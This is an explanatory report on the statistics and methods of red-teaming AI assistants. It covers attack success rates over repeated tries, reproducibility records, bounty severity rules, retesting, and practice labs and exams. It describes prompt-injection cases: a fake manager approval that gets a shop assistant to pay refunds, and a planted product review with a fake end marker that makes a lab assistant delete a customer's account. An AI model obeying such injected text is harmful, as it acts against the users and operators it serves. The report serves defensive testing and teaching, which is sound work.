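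All these figures assume roughly independent trials. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial, because each message depends on the ones before it. Kaur warns that counting such messages separately is the most likely way for a company to exaggerate its evidence. A second trial means starting over with a different tester who hasn't seen the first one's notes.

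One adaptive trial can still provide more evidence than hundreds of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, because the campaign had a 90% chance of failing against an acceptable system and a 10% chance of failing against an unsafe one. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, five failed campaigns in a row would raise the odds only about 7.6 times. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the calculation. A company that wants real ones has to run the same campaign against a system with a known weakness. The shop could give its testers a copy of the assistant with the refund limit switched off and count how many obtain more than $100.

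Kaur had to assume the harm rates too, because companies publish few reliable estimates. Testing for very rare harms takes an impractical number of prompts. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm can't double the odds in favour of the safer possibility. Kaur argues that in such cases companies should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

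### Published results at one and many attempts

Anthropic publishes some of its prompt injection results for both a single attempt and many attempts. Several of these results come from an indirect injection benchmark that Gray Swan created with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AI developers. The version Anthropic described in September 2026 has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. The attacks are meant to make the agent leak private data, destroy files or spend money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models.

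The first four rows of the table come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's results from July. The safeguards in those rows are the ones Anthropic describes for the September version, which may differ slightly from the July version. The last three rows are Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat.

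| Target | Attacker | Safeguards | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | Standard filters, none specific to injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | The same | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | The same | Those of the public service, if any | | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The same | Those of the public service, if any | | 20.0% within 15 |
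| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Prompt injection | None | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Prompt injection | Switched on | | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Prompt injection | None | 0% | 0% within 200 |

The Gray Swan figures show the effect of variation again. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on average. If every attack had the same chance, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

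Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts is a tenth of Sol's, but the test conditions differed. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add their own safeguards. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored attacks to those models. The gap is large enough that Opus 5 is probably more resistant to these attacks, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

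The results for Opus 4.6 depend more on what the agent was doing than on the number of attempts. No attack succeeded in the coding environment, while more than three quarters succeeded within 200 attempts on the graphical interface. The choice of attacker can also affect the success rate. VentureBeat reports that Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. A stronger attacker or harder tasks could explain the higher rate, so it doesn't show that the newer model is weaker.

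A test's name can make it unclear which success rate a company is reporting. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic used what it calls a "Best-of-N" attacker, which combines known injection techniques and gets 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic calculated these rates as a share of all attacks, although the name "Best-of-N" suggests the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If every attack had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because attacks and environments differ, but we can't tell how much lower from the average alone.

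OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 raise the same difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct injections by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the success rate averaged 3.77%. Both are rates per attack, and they come from different tests than Gray Swan's 20.0%, so the figures don't conflict.

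The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair, independent sample of the web pages the agent will meet, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios where attacks succeed. More attempts in the same 129 scenarios would make the result for those pages more certain, but lowering the bound for other pages would require new scenarios.

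## What must be recorded so that a finding can be reproduced and retested?

One of the shop's attacks, a fake manager approval, obtained a $400 refund in 10 of 50 attempts. Others will want to reproduce that result before they act on it, but they may mean different things by "reproduce".

### Three meanings of reproduction

| Claim | How to check it | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Replay one recorded attempt and compare the text | A developer looking for the cause |
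| The same attack succeeds at a similar rate | Repeat the attack many times and compare the rates | An auditor checking the report |
| Another tester finds the same weakness with different wording | Give a new tester the goal but not the attack | A researcher studying this type of system |

A developer who can get identical output can change one line of the system prompt, replay the attempt and see whether the refund request disappears. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks and defences, local models allow exact replay if the seed, settings, hardware and software stay the same. If the shop rents its model, the developer can still confirm this fault by sending the recorded tool call to the refund function and checking that it pays without an approval.

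An auditor can reproduce the finding without any two replies matching. If the auditor repeats the attack 50 times and gets six refunds, that 12% rate is consistent with the original 20%, because chance alone often produces a gap that large. But if 50 attempts produce no refunds, the auditor should look for a difference in the conditions, because that would almost never happen at a true rate of 20%.

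A researcher may want to know whether assistants that pay refunds tend to accept false claims of approval. A second tester who gets a refund with a new message provides better evidence that they do than one who reuses the original message. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions given to testers affect the outcome, so the weakness may still exist even if the second tester fails.

It can be hard to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, gives this as one reason the programme excludes jailbreaks. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it couldn't find clear rules for identifying duplicates.

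### The run record, field by field

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model identifier and date | The name the application requested, the name the provider reported, the provider and the API version |
| System prompt | The full text and its hash |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, seed and token limit, including any left at their defaults |
| Tool definitions | The descriptions the model read and the version of the code behind them |
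| Retrieved content | The text of each document, in the order the model received it |
| Full conversation | The complete context for every model call, with tool calls and results |
| Failed attempts | Every refusal, block, error and timeout, with the reason for any exclusion |
| Timestamps | The start and end of each model call and tool call, with the time zone |
| Judge version | The success criterion, the judge's code or prompt, its model and settings, and any human corrections |
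| Environment image | The container or machine image, the configuration and the code version |
| Reset procedure | The reset script, when it ran and the result of the check afterwards |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing tool that logs most of these fields for AI agents. It records the requested and reported model names and saves the exact request sent to the provider, so a researcher can see what the agent read instead of guessing from its answer. The agent can't see the logging program. The shop's application should also keep its logging out of the assistant's context, because the logging could reveal the test.

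Testers often edit the harness during an assessment, and a version number won't capture changes they haven't saved to version control. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, therefore lists the changed files in each run's manifest, a file that describes the run. It publishes manifests only for complete runs of its main benchmark. A red team should keep incomplete runs too, since a timeout can hide a successful attack.

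*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends storing prompt hashes and any version information in the provider's response headers. A hash can show that a prompt has changed, but nobody can recover the old prompt from it, so the team needs to store the text as well. The paper also advises storing only sanitised outputs. This protects readers, but a new judge can't rescore the original outputs if they weren't kept. The shop could restrict access to the originals and put sanitised copies in the report.

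For manual tests, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests routing traffic through a proxy that captures every attack and taking a screenshot of each success. A screenshot isn't enough by itself. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw from a well-written report with a clear video, and they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred tries. A count of attempts would have helped. If a report gives 10 successes in 50 attempts and the staff get none in 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because at a true success rate of 20%, 30 straight failures would happen only about 0.1% of the time. The staff can then start comparing test conditions.

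### A sample finding

The details below are invented.

| Finding 3 | The assistant pays large refunds after a false claim of approval |
|---|---|
| Result | 10 successes in 50 attempts (20%; 95% interval 10% to 34%) |
| Attack | One message from a customer, claiming that a manager approved $400 for order 4417. Full text in the run record |
| Success criterion | More than $100 refunded on one test order without prior staff approval, according to the refund database |
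| Conditions | Staging copy, 12 to 13 October 2026, fixed model version, live system prompt and settings, full reset before each attempt |
| Excluded attempts | Two, which hit a rate limit before the model received the message. The harness replaced both |
| Other wordings | 3 successes from 20 different messages, tried once each |
| Cause | The refund function does not check for staff approval |
| Retest when | The model, system prompt, filters or refund function changes |

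A success rate should be recorded with the number of attempts, because "20%" could mean one success in five attempts or 200 in 1,000. The 50 attempts used to measure the rate should also come from a new run, not the one in which the attack first looked promising.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the name `chat-latest`. Databricks, a data platform that offers other companies' models, announced that it would redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November. A harness that logged only the requested name would record the old and new models' replies under the same name.

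A fixed, dated version prevents silent model changes, but only until the provider retires it. OpenAI scheduled the dated version `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to shut down on 11 December 2026, the same day as plain `gpt-5`. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give only two weeks for previews, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten either period. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model return a 404 error.

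Published experiments also become harder to repeat when providers retire the models they used. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) released the logs of 400 runs, the code, the server configuration and the exact names of the four models it tested. It appeared in May, and Anthropic retired one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 June. Databricks listed a retirement date of 9 October for the same model, so other researchers could have used it there for a while longer. Another of the four, from the Qwen family, has public weights, so researchers can run it without relying on a provider. Freenor and colleagues measured differences between attacks using a GPT-4o version that was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

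Providers can also remove settings and stored files. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, so a team repeating a test of an older Claude model at a temperature of 0.7 has to request an earlier version. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts and evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026. After that, a run record that held only a prompt's ID would not be enough to repeat the test unless the team had copied the prompt's text.

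| What the team keeps | What it preserves | What it can't preserve |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | Access to the same named model until retirement | Access afterwards, or the provider's filters, hardware and serving software |
| Stored transcripts | Evidence of what happened, which a new judge can rescore | Replies to new wordings, or the current success rate |
| A local copy of an open model | The weights, for as long as the team stores them | A hosted service's filters and surrounding software |

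A local copy also needs software that can run it. Feffer and colleagues used a specially compressed build of GLM-5.2 and had to patch the program used to run it, so anyone repeating their work needs the patches as well as the weights. For hosted models, *SoK* treats each result as a measurement taken at a particular time, not a permanent property of the model.

Once the model is gone, the shop should mark the finding as expired, because nobody can confirm the 20% rate any longer. The part about the refund function should stay open, because the function still doesn't check for approval and a new model may request the same payment.

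It's best to use the notice period before a model is retired to run the attack against both the old model and its replacement. OpenAI's model list includes a shutdown date that software can read, so the harness could warn the team in time. After that date, some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for the old model. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but gives no date.

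### How serious is an attack that works once in 50 tries?

After one success in 50 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the team should repeat the attack a few hundred times before rating it. If the true rate turns out to be 2%, a customer who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one refund, but the chance is 6% if the shop blocks the customer after three suspicious requests. At $400 per success, each attempt is worth an average of $8 to the attacker, and typing a message takes almost no effort.

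Published rules differ widely on attacks that succeed only some of the time. The table compares the safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March with severity schemes from Microsoft, OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute. In the example, a seller plants an instruction that makes the assistant send the seller a customer's address, without a click, in one attempt out of 50.

| Scheme | How it treats reliability | The example |
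|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Attacks that hijack a victim's agent must work at least 50% of the time | Not eligible in this category |
| Microsoft's severity classification | No minimum rate; considers the security impact and ease of exploitation | Critical by impact |
| OWASP's AIVSS | No field for a measured rate; unpredictable behaviour raises the score | Depends on the agent's abilities |
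| Japan AI Safety Institute's risk matrix | Feasibility depends mainly on the skill, tools and access an attacker needs | High, if the attack needs no special skill and the address counts as confidential |

Some programmes exclude these attacks however reliable they are. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's dedicated AI programme doesn't cover prompt injections or jailbreaks, although Google still encourages people to report them. The December 2024 rules for Microsoft's Copilot bounty require a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, so an update released between discovery and review can disqualify a finding.

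AIVSS starts from a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws, and adds points for an agent's abilities:

`AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 - CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor`

The factor sum is the total of ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, covering properties such as autonomy, access to tools and non-determinism. Suppose the missing approval check has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the assistant's factor sum is 5. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because a working attack exists, and the mitigation factor is 1 because there are no mitigations. The result is 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high. If the assistant were fully deterministic instead of highly variable, the factor sum would fall to 4 and the score to 7.6. OWASP says that assessments of agents need to shift from "exploitability"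 to "probability", but this formula gives the same score to an attack that works 2% of the time and one that works 90% of the time.

Companies that pay for reports have good reasons to discount unreliable attacks. If an attack works 2% of the time, their staff would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once. Anyone who sends thousands of random prompts will also collect some flukes and judging errors. Sometimes the attacker can't retry. A seller who wants a particular customer's address might get a single chance, when that customer asks about a return, and would probably fail with an unreliable attack.

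The case against discounting is that many attackers can retry or reach many victims at once. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that a 50% rule, applied naively to AI systems, excludes most real findings, and gives the example of an injection that works 8% of the time. An attacker who could try it 50 times against one target would have a 98% chance of success. Conventional security testers don't dismiss a race condition just because it takes hundreds of tries to exploit.

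A 50% threshold is also hard to apply with few attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed four times or fewer in ten attempts 38% of the time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a required number of attempts. Its threshold may still be a sensible way to decide which reports earn money, but the shop should rate the attack by the damage a success would do and the number of tries an attacker can realistically make. A 2% attack deserves a lower rating if failures have real consequences for the attacker or quickly lead to a block. If the attacker can keep trying without consequences, the attack should count as serious.

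### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the developers say they have fixed the fake-approval attack. The testers run the original message 14 times and get no refunds. If the repair did nothing and the true rate is still 20%, the chance of this result is:

`(1 - 0.20)^14 = 0.044`

About 4% of the time, then, an unrepaired assistant would pass. How convincing 14 clean attempts are depends heavily on the original success rate.

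| Original success rate | Chance of 14 clean attempts with no repair | Clean attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 5 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 23% | 29 |
| 2% | 75% | 149 |

The original 20% was an estimate from 50 attempts, and the true rate could have been as low as 10%. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both rounds, gives about a 7% probability that all ten successes would fall in the first round if the repair had no effect. Getting that below 5% takes 16 clean attempts. A partial repair can also pass, because an assistant whose rate fell from 20% to 10% would produce 14 clean attempts 23% of the time. Since attempts take little time or money, the shop might as well run another 50.

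The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of findings retested. If the shop retests 20 unrepaired attacks that each work 20% of the time, with 14 attempts per attack, there is a 59% chance that at least one attack fails every time and wrongly appears fixed.

A retest can come back clean for reasons other than the developers' repair, such as a change to the provider's filters or an expired login in the harness. The testers should therefore keep the old environment image and alternate attempts between the old and repaired versions. If the attack still succeeds against the old version in about one attempt out of five but never against the repaired one, the repair is the likely reason. If it succeeds against neither, something else has changed.

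The testers also have to try new wordings, in case a new filter blocks "approved by a manager" but not "my supervisor signed this off". In the sample finding, 3 of 20 other messages (15%) succeeded. If the repair had no effect on such messages, there would still be about a 5% chance that 19 new ones all failed, so the team needs at least 19, and preferably more because the 15% is a rough estimate. The new messages should be written from the same instructions as the original 20, or the two rates won't be comparable. A separate tester who knows how the repair works should then try to get around it, as a persistent attacker would.

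No list of wordings is complete, because any model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, according to Google's review. If the developers put the approval check in the refund function's code, the testers can call the function directly, first with a $400 refund and no approval, then with two $60 refunds on the same order. That code should give the same answer every time, so they don't need dozens of repeats. They should still run the old and new messages through the assistant to check whether it still requests the payment and whether customers with genuine approvals still get their money.

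## Why are practice labs and exams with a live model hard to solve and to grade?

Security testers often learn in practice labs, which are deliberately vulnerable systems that anyone enrolled may attack. In a lab with a live model, the same attack can get different responses on different attempts, as it can with the shop's assistant. The shop's testers can check the server logs and the refund database, but a learner usually sees only the chat. When an attack fails, the learner has to guess whether the idea was wrong, the model happened to refuse, or the lab is broken.

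### What a conventional lab takes for granted

In a conventional web-security lab, the designer builds a small website with a known flaw, such as a search box open to SQL injection, and hides a flag behind it, which is a secret string that proves the learner got in. The designer has a solution that works every time, and a program compares the submitted flag with the stored one. OffSec, a company that trains and certifies security testers, uses virtual machines as targets on its platform. Learners can revert these machines to an earlier state, and a correct flag updates the score at once.

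| Assumption in a conventional lab | What happens with a live model |
|---|---|
| The right input always works | The same input may work on one attempt in five |
| A failure means the input was wrong | The model may have refused by chance |
| The published solution works for everyone | Some learners have to reword or repeat it |
| A flag is either found or not found | The model may invent a flag, or change a few letters of the real one |
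| A revert restores the whole target | A revert doesn't undo a provider's changes to a hosted model |

The second assumption is probably the hardest to give up. In NCC Group's *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, an application answers "Insecure" despite an injection meant to make it answer "Secure" every time. A tester used to SQL injection might conclude that the application is protected, so NCC Group asks what happens if the tester repeats the input.

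One failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Suppose a learner thinks an attack is equally likely to never work or to work 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it never works rises from 50% to only 56%. After 14 failures in a row, it is about 96%.

### PortSwigger's live-model labs

PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, runs several labs of this kind. The target in *Lab: Indirect prompt injection* is a shop whose chat assistant can edit and delete customer accounts. A simulated customer, carlos, often asks the assistant about a leather jacket. The learner posts a review of the jacket that contains a fake end-of-review marker, followed by a message that appears to come from the customer and asks the assistant to delete the account. When carlos next asks about the jacket, the assistant reads the review and deletes his account, which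 solves the lab.

PortSwigger publishes a step-by-step solution but warns that, despite extensive testing, it "cannot guarantee" how the live chat will respond, so learners may have to rephrase their prompts or change the process slightly. In a newer lab, an AI-powered scanner logged in as carlos reads blog posts. PortSwigger advises learners to reword the prompt or repeat the scan if the model doesn't respond as expected.

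The advice is sound, but a learner who rewords the attack after every refusal never finds out whether the first version would have worked on the second try. The jacket lab also adds a wait that the learner can't control, because nothing happens until carlos asks his question.

### What learners report

Few independent accounts of these labs and exams exist, and most are short forum posts. People who solve a lab without trouble have little reason to post, so the accounts show what can go wrong but not how often. Exam rules keep the longer accounts vague. OffSec prohibits candidates from discussing its exams online. Belt, in *Retex*, describes preparing for a rival exam from Hack The Box but leaves out the exam scenarios because the company threatens legal action against anyone who publishes them.

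Some labs stop responding altogether, and then no change to the attack can help. Tien (2024), in *LLM labs not working*, reported that the assistant in PortSwigger's labs appeared to be typing but never replied. Changing browsers and reconnecting didn't help. Two other learners had the same problem, and PortSwigger was still looking for the cause four days after the first post.

Inconsistent replies are harder to diagnose. In *AI Plugin Injection*, a thread on the forum of the training company Immersive Labs, UV needed 15 attempts to get a prompt to work and didn't know why. If UV sent the same text each time, that result fits any success rate between about 0.2% and 23% per attempt. Or UV may have changed the wording along the way, in which case the last version might have been much better than the first.

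Leftover data can block a learner who already knows the solution. Benjamin (2024), in *Indirect prompt injection (LLM attacks), email doesn't delete with account*, was repeating the jacket lab, which he had solved before. He got the assistant to delete his own test account, as the solution recommends, and then couldn't register again because the site still tied his email address to the deleted account. A PortSwigger employee solved the lab using the written solution. Romeo (2024), in *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs not solving*, had an attack that worked on his own account, but carlos never seemed to ask about the product. The employee solved that lab too. Someone else's success shows that the lab can work, but it doesn't rule out a fault in one learner's copy.

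Learners can also mistake the effects of a wrong approach for a fault in the lab. On the Immersive Labs forum, a user named Megan asked whether a lab was still solvable, because it froze at the fifth prompt and answered "NICE TRY!" when she thought she had succeeded. An engineer who had helped build the lab couldn't reproduce the freeze and explained that the message came from a defence in the model's instructions. Megan later solved the lab and said she had focused too much on the database and too little on the AI.

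Other accounts are less worrying. *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* covers a twelve-module course and complains about heavy mathematics and slow model retraining, but not about slow or inconsistent chatbots. 1337's *Certified AI/ML Pentester* describes an exam in which most jailbreak prompts from practice sites worked again with small changes. The author lost about 40 minutes to an error that was unrelated to the model and was fixed by restarting the laptop. That was about a sixth of the exam, which lasts four hours according to *Certified AI/ML Pentester Review*.

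### How chance adds up over three steps

Suppose a lab has three steps. The learner has to get the assistant to reveal its tools, then accept a false identity, then read out a protected file. The learner knows the right message for each step, each message works 20% of the time, and each reply takes 40 seconds.

If the lab keeps the learner's progress, each step takes five attempts on average, so the whole lab takes 15 attempts, or 10 minutes. If every failure sends the learner back to the start, the learner needs three successes in a row. Getting past step 1 still takes five attempts. Each try at step 2 then costs those five attempts plus one more, and only one try in five works, so getting past step 2 takes 5 × (5 + 1) = 30 attempts. By the same reasoning, step 3 brings the total to 5 × (30 + 1) = 155 attempts, or about 103 minutes. With p for the chance of success per attempt, the two averages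 are:

`progress kept: 3/p`

`back to the start: 1/p + 1/p^2 + 1/p^3`

| Chance per attempt | Average if the lab keeps progress | Average if every failure restarts the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 attempts, 2.5 minutes | 4.8 attempts, 3 minutes |
| 50% | 6 attempts, 4 minutes | 14 attempts, 9 minutes |
| 20% | 15 attempts, 10 minutes | 155 attempts, 103 minutes |
| 10% | 30 attempts, 20 minutes | 1,110 attempts, over 12 hours |

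Some learners will need far more attempts than average. In the restarting lab with a 20% chance per attempt, about one learner in 20 would need more than 460 attempts, which take over five hours. A 30-minute session allows 45 attempts. In that time, almost everyone would finish the version that keeps progress, but only about a quarter would finish the restarting version, even though all of them know the solution.

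### OffSec's 24-hour exam

OffSec's course on attacking AI systems, AI-300, went on sale on 31 March 2026 with 11 modules, and OffSec promised to add challenge labs later. The course leads to an exam for the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate, with the first dates in July. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company network and another 24 to submit a report. They may use any tool, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI throughout.

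The network has ten machines. Six form two attack chains of three, and each chain starts from a single public entry point. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages a company's accounts and logins. Another machine has an AI flaw and becomes reachable once the candidate is inside. The last two have no deliberate flaw and are there for realism.

A machine with an AI flaw is worth 15 points, one with a conventional flaw 10, and the domain controller 5. The maximum is 100 and the pass mark is 75. The points add up to 100 only if four of the six chained machines have AI flaws, which makes five AI targets in all. A candidate who solves everything else still needs to solve four of those five to pass.

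Bad luck could therefore decide some results. Suppose a candidate knows the right attack for all five AI targets, but each attack has a 10% chance of not working before time runs out. The candidate would miss two or more targets, and fail, about 8% of the time. The 10% is invented, and OffSec may have chosen flaws that work far more reliably. The risk would be higher if a failure at the start of a chain cut off the machines behind it.

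Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* describes a seven-day practical exam, which gives candidates more time to recover from a run of refusals or a slow model.

### Copying and pasting an attack that works one time in five

OffSec wants reports thorough enough that a technically competent reader can replicate the attacks "step-by-step, via a copy/paste approach". Candidates can lose some or all of the points for a target if their documentation is poor. The rule is reasonable for conventional attacks, since a scanning command or a script should give another tester much the same result.

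A prompt that works once may not work again. OffSec's *Cybersecurity Training in the Age of AI* (2026) says AI-300 prepares people for targets where the same input doesn't always produce the same output, and where judgment matters more than a fixed recipe. If a correctly documented attack works 20% of the time, a grader who tries it three times has a 51% chance of seeing only refusals. If an attack has three steps that each work 20% of the time, a grader who runs it once from start to finish has less than a 1% chance of seeing it succeed.

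Conversations are harder to reproduce because the candidate's second message may answer a question that the model asked in its first reply. If the model asks the grader a different question, or none, the second message no longer makes sense, even if the grader copied it exactly.

Graders can mostly avoid this conflict by checking whether someone could repeat the steps, not whether the steps succeed again. OffSec awards points for the correct answer and for the completeness of the report, and its template shows that the answers are flags stored in files on the machines. For AI targets, the file is called `ai_vector.txt`. Submitting its contents is good evidence that a candidate got in, even if the same attack fails on the next attempt. But OffSec's guide has no rule for attacks that work only some of the time, so candidates can't be sure how a grader would treat one.

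The OffSec (2026) report template already has instructions for documenting prompts and model interactions, and an appendix for the history of candidates' AI sessions. Candidates are safest if they also give the number of attempts, as in the shop's sample finding, and explain what to do after a refusal.

Graders also have to deal with different routes to the same result. OffSec's *Preparing for AI Security Testing Through the OSAI* reports that Paul Campbell, who leads an offensive security team at Cisco and took part in the course's early access programme, acknowledged that lab answers are hard to standardise when several approaches can lead to valid outcomes. This is a paraphrase in a promotional case study, but it is believable because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. A deterministic lab can also have several valid routes, but with a live model two learners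 may need different wording even for the same route.

### What designers can do

Saving the learner's progress helps most for the least effort. A single checkpoint after the first step of the three-step lab cuts the average from 155 attempts to 35, which take about 23 minutes. The designer could give the learner a code that opens the next step, or let the learner return to a saved copy of the conversation. The saved copy suits attacks that build up over several messages, because it keeps the context that made the earlier steps work.

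Like the shop's testers, designers should judge success by the state of the system wherever they can. PortSwigger's jacket lab checks whether the account is gone, and in another of its labs the learner submits carlos's API key in a field PortSwigger provides. A goal that consists only of text is harder to grade. In *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one learner couldn't get a model to give a shade of blue as a person's favourite colour, though another had passed. The task's designer has to decide whether "navy" or "the colour of the sky" counts.

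State checks also give equal credit to different routes, which solves part of Campbell's problem, but they can accept routes the designer never intended. If a learner guessed carlos's password and deleted the account by hand, the check would pass without any attack on the model. An exam should therefore keep its own record of the conversations, so that graders can confirm what happened without repeating it. PortSwigger already collects logs of AI interactions in its newer labs.

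The model should stay fixed for as long as possible. HackerDNA's *Prompt Injection* describes a lab in which each learner attacks a private machine with a small, locally run model. But somebody has to supply the hardware to run a local model. McCabe, who took a course that ran on the learner's own computer, would have preferred online labs and recommends a decent graphics processor.

Hosted models, which Microsoft's Playground Labs also use, avoid that cost, but the host can withdraw them. In *Error calling LLM in "Exploring LLM Capabilities" lab*, Dhruv_06 ran an unmodified exercise from a general AI course and got an error because the model was no longer available. The host had withdrawn many models within a few days, and the course staff had to update the exercises. A fixed version name wouldn't have prevented this, so designers also need to watch for retirement notices.

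Before release, the designer should run the reference solution about 100 times and publish how often it works. A learner who knows that the rate is 20% can plan for 14 tries instead of giving up after three. If the designer raises the rate to 50%, the restarting three-step lab takes 14 attempts instead of 155. HackerDNA instead reports that 83% of 18 players, probably 15 people, solved its lab. The 95% interval for that figure is roughly 59% to 96%, and it doesn't show how many attempts they needed.

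A status line showing the time of the model's last correct answer and the usual waiting time would keep learners from attacking a model that is down. The lab could update it by sending the model a harmless question every few minutes. Running the reference solution every night would also catch faults that this check misses, such as a simulated customer who has stopped asking about jackets.

Resets should be quick and complete. HackerDNA's machines take one to two minutes to start, and learners can restart them for free. The restarting lab produces 124 failures on average, so if the learner had to rebuild the machine after each one, at 90 seconds per rebuild, resets would add about three hours to the 103 minutes of replies. The reset also has to remove leftover data such as Benjamin's email address.

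### Telling a wrong approach from bad luck or a broken lab

A learner who is stuck can work through the following checks in order. The examples come from PortSwigger's jacket lab, whose solution already includes some of them.

1. **Ask a harmless question with a known answer**, such as what the jacket costs. If no reply arrives, the problem is in the lab or the connection. Reload the page, start a new instance, restart the computer and look for reports from other learners before changing the attack.

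2. **Check that the planted text reaches the model.** PortSwigger's solution has the learner post a review claiming that an umbrella is out of stock, then ask the assistant about the umbrella. If the assistant never repeats the claim over several tries, better wording in the same place probably won't help.

3. **Check that the action is possible.** The learner asks the assistant to change the email address on the learner's own account, then tries the injection on that account before using it on carlos. If it works there but carlos's account survives, check that the review is on the right product and give carlos time to ask. After that, suspect the simulated customer.

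4. **Repeat the attack without changing a word**, in a new conversation each time. As in the shop's retest, 14 failures in a row are good evidence against a 20% success rate, and at 40 seconds each they take just over nine minutes. Ruling out a lower rate takes more attempts.

5. **Read the failures before rewording.** If the same fixed message comes back every time, as in Megan's lab, a defence is probably recognising the attack and more repeats would be wasted. If the assistant sometimes starts the action and then stops, the attack may be close. Change one thing and run another batch.

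6. **Run the published solution on a fresh instance**, if there is one, and repeat it as in step 4. If it fails as well, report the exact text, the number of attempts, the times and the answer to the harmless question.

An exam has no published solution to try, and the support staff may refuse to discuss the tasks. OffSec's staff, for example, help only with technical problems. OffSec extends the time only for faults on its own side, and only if nobody has booked the same exam network next; otherwise it offers a free retake. If the model doesn't answer a harmless question, the candidate should report it immediately, with the time and a screenshot, instead of spending another hour on the prompt.
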